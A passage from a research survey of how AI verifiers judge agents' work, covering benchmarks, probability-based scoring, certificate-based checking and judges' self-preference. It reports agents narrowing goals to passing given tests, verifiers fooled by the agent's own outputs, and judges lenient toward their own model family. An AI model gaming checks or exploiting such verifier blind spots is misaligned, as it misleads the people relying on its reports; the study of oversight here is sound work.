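| Qwen 3.6 27B | Yes | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | No | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% |
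| Gemma 4 31B | No | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% |

Lù and colleagues tested eight models both with and without tools. Four did better with tools and four did worse. With tools, GPT-5.5 judged both valid and invalid work more accurately. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, rejected slightly more invalid work with tools but also far more valid work.

Part of the reason may be that weaker models don't look at enough of the record. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 11.9 screenshots per recording, Qwen 3.6 27B opened 6.0 and Gemma 4 31B opened 1.0. The prompt required verifiers to look at one or more, so Gemma did about the minimum. A direct judge can't skip evidence this way, because it is given every screenshot. But the number of screenshots opened doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30.2 and gained almost nothing from tools.

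The two setups being compared also differed in more than their tools. The direct judges saw screenshots shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, and for some models, including Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers merged four screenshots into one image. The software surrounding the model, called the harness, also affects accuracy, so a model that seems to be a poor agentic verifier may just be in the wrong harness. Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 71.6% with the Codex harness and 51.2% with OpenHands.

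The hard subset may exaggerate how much tools hurt the open-weight models. The three models that selected it worked as agentic verifiers, and one was a larger Qwen model, so the subset could contain many pairs that a Qwen model with tools is especially likely to misjudge. On the easier pairs, Qwen 3.6 27B was still better without tools, but by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.2 on the hard subset. However, Lù and colleagues found that the ranking of verifiers stayed nearly the same when each of the three models chose the hard pairs alone.

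### Why the record does not define success

Lù and colleagues also gave Qwen 3.6 27B the recordings without the instructions. It called 98.9% of them successful, whether or not they matched their instructions. This is unsurprising, since a recording of someone competently drawing a pentagon doesn't show that the user asked for a triangle. However closely a verifier examines the record, it also needs to know what the person asked for.

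The instruction was of little use without the evidence either. With the instruction and only the last screenshot, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as guessing. With the instruction and a list of the actions but no screenshots, it was 57.7%. A judge without the instruction would do better on ordinary agent failures, because it can recognize a crash or an endless loop without knowing the task.

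People had trouble confirming success even when they had the instruction. After review, 462 of the 850 recordings were still in doubt, even though the annotators had carried out their own instructions in all of them. The reviewers eventually kept 135 of these and dropped the other 327, or 38% of all the recordings, because they could not resolve their concerns. Some of the dropped recordings may contain real mistakes. Others may follow an instruction that has two reasonable readings, or leave out the screen that would show whether the task succeeded.

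Dropping the doubtful cases was reasonable for a benchmark, which needs labels that people can trust. But an agent's user can't drop them, and a verifier that does well on clear examples of valid work may do worse on doubtful ones. All 850 invalid examples stayed in after their own review, probably because one clear mismatch shows that work is invalid, whereas reviewers have to check every requirement to show that it is valid.

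Lù and colleagues did not have independent annotators label the same examples to see how often they agreed, so it is hard to know how far 80.9% is from what a careful person would achieve. Agreement can be high for narrower criteria. Nam and colleagues had two people independently list the information an agent needed to see for 50 of their tasks, and a third person found the two lists equivalent for 48. Those annotators shared guidelines, though, and agreeing on what to look for is easier than agreeing on whether a 121-step recording contains it.

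AgentHorizon has other limits. People made the recordings, so they contain none of the loops, stalls and gradual drift that agents produce. All the instructions are in English. The verifiers had only screenshots and a log of actions, whereas the checkers in OpenComputer read the data inside the applications directly. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected one valid recording on the grounds that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder, which a program with access to the disk could have checked.

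### Extracting evidence before judging

A judge can also condense a long record into a shorter one with only the relevant facts. Nam and colleagues' judge first writes down the visible text and other cues in the screenshots, such as icons and badges. It then searches these notes for items that match the agent's claims and the information that people listed for the task. Finally, it decides whether the matched items support the claims and cover everything on the list.

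The same judge model agreed with people more often when it read extracted notes than when it saw screenshots of the same attempts. With notes, it agreed with people 89% of the time on attempts of up to 17 steps, 97% on those of 18 to 34 steps and 89% on those of 35 to 50. With screenshots, agreement ranged from 58% to 72%, depending on the length of the attempt and on whether the judge saw the whole attempt at lower resolution or eight screenshots at a time. No attempt was longer than 50 steps, so these results don't show how well either method works on the much longer records of jobs that take days.

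Extraction can also lose the detail that matters. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes left out what the photo showed. The later steps work from the notes, so they could not recover that detail. The method seems safest when the verifier can go back from a note to the original screenshot.

Some disagreements were about how much evidence is enough, so better extraction would not help. In one case, a person and a GPT judge accepted an answer based on search results, while judges built on Qwen and Gemini required the agent to have opened the city's own alerts page.

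### Marking progress step by step

A verifier can also split the question into parts instead of splitting the record. In Wang and colleagues' OSWorld-Pro, the judge receives the whole trajectory in a single request and marks every step against a list of subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. A request can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of this size.

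Judging directly, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as a person at deciding which subgoals the agent had completed. GPT-5.5 did much worse as a direct judge in AgentHorizon, but it is an older model, and those examples were deliberately near misses. Having a list of specific subgoals to look for, instead of one long instruction, probably also helps.

The judge was weaker on whether a step made progress, with an F1 score of 74.7 out of 100 compared with 94.1 for a person. People also find this harder to judge. For example, if an agent adds a new function to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably count the step as progress or not. More reasoning did not always help. People marked subgoals as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% of cases with no reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning therefore made it more likely to treat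 an impossible subgoal as possible.

Marking each step also reveals detours. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to any of them. Wasted steps cost money, and an action outside the task might also be a bad side effect. A list of subgoals covers only what the agent should do, so the verifier needs a separate instruction to look for unwanted actions.

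### When part of the record is missing

Agents on long jobs often shorten their own records. An agent may summarise its earlier work to save space, hand part of the job to another agent, or run several steps through one tool that returns only the result. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how shortened records affect a verifier. They took finished trajectories from four benchmarks and hid part of each one, without changing the work, the question or the right answer. They then counted how often a verifier that had judged the original record correctly gave a wrong verdict or no usable answer on the shortened one.

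Across seven models and four ways of prompting them, verifiers lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when several steps appeared as one action, 30.9% when another agent's work appeared only as a result, and 20.3% when a marker replaced part of the earlier history. The last figure may not apply to real summaries, which keep some of the facts and can get others wrong. All three figures exclude any wrong verdicts that became right.

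Giving no verdict is often better than giving a wrong one. When several steps appeared as one action, verifiers that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases they had previously got right, and no verdict in 0.7%. Verifiers that first had to say whether the evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. If the evidence is no longer there, declining to answer is correct, provided that someone then looks at the case, so the second group's much higher total of wrong and missing verdicts does not necessarily mean that it did worse.

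Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. Some of the recovery comes from asking again. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, a second try with the same shortened record recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts. Adding the names of the hidden actions, without their contents, recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring the exact record recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from restoring the missing evidence.

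For work that matters, it seems safer to give the verifier the original steps from the start, at least for the parts of the job that the acceptance criteria depend on. Sheshanarayana and Goli also tested keeping the full record in storage and letting verifiers request hidden steps. These verifiers still lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when several steps appeared as one action. A verifier may not detect that anything important is missing, and so may not request it.

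## Turning evidence into a verdict

Once a verifier has its evidence, it still has to reach a decision. This decision is often used for best-of-N selection, in which an agent attempts a task N times and the verifier chooses which attempt to deliver. This can help a lot because agents often succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Terminal-Bench V2, for example, is a benchmark of hard jobs that agents do by typing commands, such as recovering a database or speeding up a query. Its official tests determine which attempts pass. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the attempts of all the agents on its leaderboard and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks.

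Kwok and colleagues choose among attempts by scoring each one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, instead list what the task requires, check each requirement and compute a verdict from the results. They record the requirements, checks and verdict in what they call a certificate. They also compared the two methods on the same attempts.

### Scoring with probabilities

A simple scoring judge reads a trajectory and gives it a score, say from 1 to 5. Many attempts get the same score, which doesn't help in choosing between them. On Terminal-Bench, a judge of this kind gave both attempts in a pair the same score 26.7% of the time.

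The written number leaves out some of what the model has computed. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Suppose a judge rates two revenue memos on a five-point scale. For the memo in euros, it assigns a 90% probability to a score of 5 and 10% to a score of 4. For the memo in dollars, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The most likely score is 5 for both memos, but the average weighted by probability is higher for the memo in euros (4.9) than for the memo in dollars (4.6).

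Kwok and colleagues use these averages. Their prompt contains the task, one criterion and two trajectories labelled A and B. It asks the model to analyse both and then rate each on a 20-point scale. The scale uses letters instead of numbers, probably because a model may split a two-digit number into two tokens. The score of a trajectory is

R(x, τ) = 1/(C × K) × Σ(c = 1 to C) Σ(k = 1 to K) Σ(g = 1 to G) p_θ(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

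Here x is the task and τ is the trajectory. G is the number of points on the scale, v_g is the token for point g, and φ(v_g) is that point's numerical value. The term p_θ(v_g | x, c, τ) is the probability that the model θ gives to the token when it judges the trajectory on criterion c. The innermost sum is the average score from one reading, such as the 4.9 above. The formula then averages these scores over C criteria and K repeated readings. Repeated readings can differ because the model writes a new analysis before each score.

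The next step puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so 4.9 becomes 0.975 and 4.6 becomes 0.90. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning differences in strength into chances of winning, then gives a preference for attempt i over attempt j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j))

For the two memos, the preference is 0.519. Preferences are useful for ranking attempts, but they don't measure the verifier's confidence, so this doesn't mean there is a 51.9% chance that the first memo is better. Scores on the new scale differ by at most 1, so a preference can't exceed 0.73, even if the verifier assigns 100% probability to one attempt being perfect and the other worthless.

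### Picking a winner

Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons (20 × 19 ÷ 2). Kwok and colleagues need fewer because they compare most attempts only with a few promising ones, called pivots. With three pivots, the tournament works as follows.

1. Arrange the 20 attempts in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours, which takes 20 comparisons. Each attempt appears once as A and once as B, so any preference the model has for one position tends to cancel out.
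2. Make the three attempts with the highest average preference the pivots.
3. Compare each of the other 17 attempts with each pivot, which takes 51 comparisons, and the pivots with one another, which takes 3.
4. Deliver the attempt with the highest average preference over all its comparisons.

With N attempts and k pivots, the method makes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For N = 20 and k = 3, that is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74. The actual number can be lower because the method skips any pair it already compared in the ring.

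Skipping so many comparisons reduces accuracy only slightly. In a test with 20 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, the verifier chose a successful attempt for 67.42% of tasks when it compared every pair. The tournament with three pivots reached 66.17% with only 36% as many comparisons. A random choice would have succeeded 52.64% of the time. A single pivot reached 65.83%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few comparisons.

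Like any comparison, the tournament produces a winner even when every attempt is bad. To reject them all, the analyst would need a minimum acceptable score, and a good ranking doesn't show where to set it.

### What finer scores add

To find out what improves the scores, Kwok and colleagues took pairs of attempts at the same Terminal-Bench task, one successful and one failed. They counted how often the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the successful attempt higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

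| Change to the scoring | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the coarsest scoring to 20 score tokens | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 reading to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From 1 criterion to 3 | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected format, and whether its logs were free of errors. Repeated readings reduce random variation, but they can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Even the best setting in the table ranked the failed attempt first in more than a fifth of the pairs.

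Finer scores help partly by forcing a choice. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to make a database query faster without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, it gave up on that run and instead ran the original query on a copy of the database, to which it had added indexes to speed up searches. The copy could return tied rows in a different order, so matching its output proved little. Gemini's analyses identified this problem but made it sound minor.

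Kwok and colleagues had the model judge this pair 100 times. The written scores, on a five-point scale, put the successful attempt ahead 12 times and tied the other 88. Average scores on the same scale put it ahead 69 times and behind 31 times, and using 20 points put it ahead 77 times and behind 23 times. Breaking the 88 ties with a coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices in total, so the probabilities do contain useful information. But the written scores never put the failed attempt ahead, while the 20-point scores did so 23 times. The 20-point scores are therefore better for someone who has to pick one of the two attempts, but worse for someone who could ask a person about the ties.

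Selection improves results less than the pairwise tests might suggest. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of Terminal-Bench V2 tasks with a single attempt, and choosing among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, a difference of about three tasks. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so selecting by score achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. An earlier test, which Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) posted in April, showed a similar improvement for Claude Opus 4.6, from 81.8% to 86.4%.

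On SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in open-source programs, Kwok and colleagues took one attempt at each fault from each of three models and chose among them. The chosen attempts succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models. The best model succeeded 76.8% of the time on its own, so someone already using it would have gained only 1.4 percentage points by adding two more attempts and the judging.

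Scoring this way also requires token probabilities, which the providers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not release. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the probabilities. With one reading, this method ranked the successful attempt first in 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written scores. With 16 readings, the gap shrank to about two percentage points.

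### From a task to a certificate

Sun and colleagues designed the certificate to record which requirements the verifier checked and what it found, which the analyst can't learn from a score of 0.975. They divide the verification among six roles, each filled by a language model with its own instructions. An ordinary program coordinates the roles and computes the verdict, so the agent's work can't pass just because a model labels it correct.

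Suppose the analyst asks the agent to "state FY2025 revenue, as given in the final financial report, in a short memo". The agent opens the draft report and delivers a memo that gives revenue as "100 million US dollars, according to the FY2025 report".

The first role, the extractor, rewrites this attempt as a set of linked claims. Some claims are recorded actions, such as opening the draft. The program ties each one to its entry in the log with a digest, a short code that changes if the entry changes. Other claims are assertions, such as "the FY2025 report gives revenue of 100 million", and link to the actions they depend on. The final claim is that the delivered memo meets the task's requirements. The extractor finishes before any checking starts, so it cannot adjust the claims to suit the results.

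Next, the compiler turns the claims into conditions that the verifier can check. For the final claim, it writes an acceptance contract, a list of acceptance criteria based on the task text and some basic information about the files as they were before the agent started. In the revenue job, the contract might require that the memo exists, that its amount matches the revenue in the final report, and that its currency matches. The compiler marks each condition as one the work must meet or should meet. It also decides whether the log is enough to settle each condition or someone has to inspect the delivered files.

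The compiler writes the contract without seeing the agent's log, claims or memo, because it might otherwise adopt the agent's reading of the task. This agent treated the draft as the FY2025 report, so a compiler that had read the memo could require the amount to match "the report cited in the memo", and the memo would pass. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that narrows its goal to passing the tests it was given.

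The contract will still omit anything the analyst needs but forgot to ask for, such as revenue without the division that the company sold.

A role called the critic then looks for mistakes in the conditions. It tries to describe a case in which wrong work meets every condition or correct work fails one. For example, if the contract required the exact text "EUR 120,000,000", the critic could object that "€0.12 billion" is just as good. The compiler can repair the conditions in response. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.

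Three more roles carry out the checks. The oracle proposes a procedure, such as using the folder's version history to find the final report, then reading its revenue line. The executor runs the procedure and saves the output. The judger checks whether the procedure tested the right thing and whether the executor followed it, and can order up to three reruns. In this case, the final report gives 120 million euros, so both the amount and the currency in the memo are wrong.

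Sun and colleagues separated the roles less strictly in their experiments than in the design. They limited each role's tools mainly through instructions in its prompt, although the roles that handled evidence also ran in an isolated environment without network access.

### How a fixed rule computes the verdict

Each check confirms the condition, refutes it, finds the evidence unavailable, or fails to finish properly. The program then applies a fixed rule to the results.

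| Verdict on the delivered work | When the program gives it |
| --- | --- |
| Verified | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, and at least one check used the delivered files |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | No check failed or refuted a "must" condition, but some evidence was unavailable or a "should" condition was refuted |
| Unverified | A check failed to finish properly, or all the evidence comes from the log |
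| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks a "must" condition |

Missing evidence can therefore never produce a pass. If the folder has no version history and nothing else shows which report is final, the evidence is unavailable and the best possible verdict is partial. If the program that reads the report crashes, the verdict is unverified. The memo's own statement that the figure comes from "the FY2025 report" is not enough for a pass, because the log cannot settle a condition that requires inspecting the files. The drawback is that good work stays unverified whenever the decisive check cannot run.

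An agent's work can pass even if the agent made a mistake along the way. Suppose the agent first notes 100 million from the draft, then finds the final report and delivers the correct memo. The program marks the early claim as refuted and lowers the status of every intermediate claim that depends on it. The memo can still pass because the final verdict depends only on the contract.

The rule is fixed, but its inputs come from language models. If the compiler leaves out the currency, or the judger approves a poor check, the program will compute the wrong verdict without any warning. The compiler also decides when the log is enough evidence, so an attempt can be verified even if only one check used the delivered files.

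### The two methods on the same attempts

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on 445 attempts that Kwok and colleagues had released, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts passed the official tests on 50 tasks, and none passed on 3, so the verifier's choice of attempt could affect the result only on the other 36.

| Method | Verifier model | Credited, of the 36 tasks | Credited, of all 89 |
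| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificates | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Scores from token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 28 | About 78 |

The main result is that certificates beat scores by six tasks when both methods used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Luna did not provide token probabilities, so the scoring method ran without its central feature. When the scoring method used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead, certificates were ahead by only about two tasks, though that comparison involves two different models. The DeepSeek figures come from the 88.0% success rate that Kwok and colleagues published for the same attempts.

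The methods also had different evidence. Sun and colleagues replayed each attempt's commands to reconstruct the files it had left behind. The certificate method could open those files and run programs on them, while the scoring method had only the log. Reading an agent's files greatly improved the verifier that Zhuge and colleagues tested, so some of the certificate method's advantage may come from the files rather than the certificates. Testing a scoring judge with the same files and tools would help separate the two effects.

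Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the scores were too close together. Of the 180 scores for the 36 tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. But the preference formula only produces values between 0.27 and 0.73, and the two preferences in each comparison average 0.5. If the 180 scores are averages from the tournament, as their range suggests, much of the clustering comes from the formula. Scores can also be close together and still be in the right order.

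#### Ties at the top

The rule for counting successes probably favoured certificates. Sun and colleagues credited a method with a task if any attempt tied for first place passed the official tests. But a user has to deliver one attempt. If a good and a bad attempt tie, picking one at random succeeds half the time, yet the method gets full credit.

Certificates can easily produce such ties because there are only five verdicts. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* also describes the tie-breaker in three different ways. The ranking formula counts violated "should" conditions, an appendix uses the share of the contract's conditions that hold, and the discussion of results uses the share of all the attempt's claims that the verifier confirmed. Two verified attempts both meet every condition in the contract, so only the third version could separate them.

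The scoring method, as published, picks only one winner, so it gets no credit for ranking a good attempt second. Ties were possible because the model wrote its scores on a 20-point scale, but Sun and colleagues give no rule for handling them.

The paper also does not report how many of the 30 successes involved ties. If 12 were ties between one good and one bad attempt, breaking those ties at random would be expected to give 24 successes, the same number as the written scores. There may have been far fewer ties. Counting each tie of this kind as half a success would have removed the uncertainty.

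The rule also hides false acceptances. If the verifier passes a bad attempt along with a good one, the task still counts as a success, so the number of credited tasks doesn't measure how often work the verifier passed is wrong.

The official tests are also imperfect. In one case, the verifier refuted an attempt that had passed them, after finding an input on which the agent's program broke a condition stated in the task. Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 4.0. Its maintainers removed tasks that had become too easy to be informative and fixed 19 others with unreliable results or faulty instructions, environments or tests. Version 2.1 may well contain similar faults.

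### The six misses

Certificates led to the wrong choice on 6 of the 36 tasks, for three different reasons.

On two tasks, Sun and colleagues found that the verifier had passed a failing attempt because it checked the agent's work against something the agent had produced. In one, which involved recovering data from a damaged database, the verifier used the agent's repaired database as its standard for the correct data, so any mistake in the repair was also in the standard. A checker who recomputes a growth rate from the agent's own workbook makes the same error.

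On two other tasks, the verifier rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause of the instructions too literally. In a video-processing task, the instructions named three Python packages that the program could use. The successful attempt also imported `sys`, a module built into Python, so the verifier rejected it. A person would probably take the clause to cover only packages that have to be installed.

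On the last two tasks, the verifier could not run the decisive checks. One task required marking the outlines of cells in images, and checking them required an image model called MobileSAM, which could not run in the verifier's isolated environment. All five attempts were left unverified. That was the right verdict, but best-of-N selection has to choose an attempt, so the program fell back on the share of claims it had confirmed for each one. This favoured an attempt that failed the official tests.

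Sun and colleagues repeated some of the judging with GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, to see whether it would avoid such errors. One task was to rank documents by their similarity to a query and deliver the fifth. An agent had ranked the documents wrongly, but Luna accepted the ranking in the agent's log as correct and verified the attempt. Terra's verdict was "partial", which Sun and colleagues count as a correction. But Terra's contract did not require the ranking to be right. Its conditions covered only what the log reported and what the delivered file contained, and all of them held except one, for which the evidence was missing. If that evidence had been available, the rule would apparently have passed the wrong answer with Terra too.

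Terra improved the verdict more clearly on a successful attempt at the same task. The task required version 1.36.8 of a software package, but a fault in the log had replaced the output of the command that printed the version number. Luna treated the missing number as proof that the agent had used the wrong version, and refuted the attempt. The rule requires conclusive evidence for a refutation, but a model decides what is conclusive. Terra's judger rejected this reasoning because the missing line didn't prove the version was wrong, and other entries could show which version the agent had used. It sent the check back, and the attempt passed.

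Terra still made the same mistakes as Luna on the database and video tasks. Sun and colleagues chose tasks on which Luna had made errors, so the test could reveal errors that Terra avoided but few that only Terra would make. The test still suggests that a stronger model is better at finding and interpreting evidence than at working out what the person who wrote the task meant. Adding a sentence to the instructions to say that Python's built-in modules are allowed would probably have prevented the false rejection in the video task.

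### Checking while the agent works

A verdict at the end can come too late if an early error has already affected days of work. A verifier that checks the early steps could catch the error before later work depends on it.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether their scores could track progress during a task. They scored successive stages of Terminal-Bench attempts and measured how consistently the score rose with the number of steps, on a scale where 1 means that it rose every time. The result was 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones. Because the score rose almost as steadily in failed attempts, a rising score gives an analyst little assurance that the agent will succeed.

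Sun and colleagues gave agents more specific feedback. The agent submits claims as it works, and the verifier checks them in the background. If the verifier refutes a claim, it gives the agent the counterexample the next time the agent contacts it. When the agent submits its final claim, the verifier checks the work against the acceptance contract. On two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to continue, up to three times for each final claim.

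Sun and colleagues ran the same agent, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without this feedback. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. In CyberGym, agents must find an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Solved only with feedback | Solved only without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
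| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Each benchmark's official scoring decided these results, so the earlier problem with ties does not arise. One FrontierMath problem shows how the feedback can help. The agent first reached the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. That answer differed from the correct one by only about one part in a thousand trillion (10⁻¹⁵), too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier showed by mathematical reasoning that the answer was wrong, and the agent then corrected it.

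Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the differences could be luck. If feedback made no difference, each disagreement between the two runs would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time. The figure is about 6% for CyberGym's 11 to 3 split and 25% for FrontierMath's 3 to 0. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence by itself, but scores on all three benchmarks moved in the same direction, which is encouraging.

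The feedback also made runs take about ten times as long, because the agent had to wait for the final check and often had to do more work afterwards. An agent took about 3 minutes to produce an attempt, but the verifier took tens of minutes to certify it once finished. The scoring method needed only about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each.

An agent without feedback could use the extra time to check its own work or make more attempts. Sun and colleagues did not compare the methods with equal computing, so the Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath results don't show that a certificate is the best use of that time. The CyberGym comparison is fairer in this respect because both versions were limited to two hours per task, although the version with feedback could still use more computing in that time.

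## When the verifier is the same model as the worker

Sun and colleagues could repeat some of their checks with a stronger model, but a company whose agent already runs on the strongest model available can't. Its verifier has to be the same model or one of similar strength from another developer, and either may share the misunderstanding that caused the agent's error.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

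Some problems take much more work to solve than to check. A person solving a Sudoku may try many combinations of digits before one works, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) suggests that this difference may explain why language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to human memory, since people often recognise a name they could not recall.

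A verifier also has a narrower job than the agent. The agent writing the revenue memo has to find the files, choose between them and write the text, and it may never open the metadata that gives the currency. A verifier checking the currency can go straight to that metadata, even if it is the same model with the same tools.

A verifier that looks for evidence of errors could catch them without being a better model than the agent, because in many failed jobs that evidence is already in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The 72% may be somewhat high, because Claude labelled the runs after they had failed, and hindsight makes contrary evidence easier to spot.

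Checking is not always easier, though. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the memo example, 90% of all the memos were good, as were 81 of the 85 that the verifier accepted (about 95%), so its gain is about 5 percentage points.

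Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions of fact. A model without sources needs about the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it. An agentic verifier can look the fact up if the right document is in the folder, so these results probably understate what it can do on office work.

### Why a model can miss its own errors

A verifier built on the same model as the worker can help catch slips, such as a number copied from the wrong row. It helps less when the model has learned something false, because the verifier has learned it too.

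*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes two early studies of self-correction, both from 2024, with discouraging results. Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their own reasoning in the same conversation without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues attributed such failures to difficulty finding the error. Newer models can do better in some settings. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 mathematics problems along with tools that returned corrupted results. Requiring a second look in the same conversation substantially reduced the harm, although the test had only 31 problems.

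Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When checking another model's work, verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often the more the two models' written solutions resembled each other.

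Part of the reason may be that strong models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. So the errors left in a Qwen3 answer are mostly ones that self-checking has already missed. All these verifiers worked without tools, so the results don't show how well a model finds its own errors when it can open the source files.

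Another possible remedy is to have the model review its work in a new conversation, where it doesn't see the reasoning that led to the error. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%.

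Adding a different model helped more. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Some records of the Claude reviews are also incomplete. The larger problem is that the errors were planted, not made by Claude, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude misses its own mistakes.

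A verifier that compares work from several models may also favour its own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons, when it deserved to win 66%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names seems a poor safeguard.

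The size of this bias is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that earlier tests often failed to separate this from bias. For agents, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards Claude's failures and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 mini was harsh on GPT-4o's failures, even though both models come from the same developer. If all the attempts come from one model, self-preference can't favour one model's work over another's, but it could still make the verifier too lenient towards every attempt.

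### Measuring how alike two models are

A different model is less useful as a verifier if it makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions. For one question, it is Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), where the sum runs over the options and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o. The agreement expected by chance is

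c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The last term accounts for the chance that both models happen to pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 86%, CAPA is (0.86 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.60. Independent models would score 0, and models that always gave the same answers with full confidence would score 1.

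Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's real accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The average correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge was 0.84.

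Much of that correlation could arise because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve high marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version and Llama got 51%.

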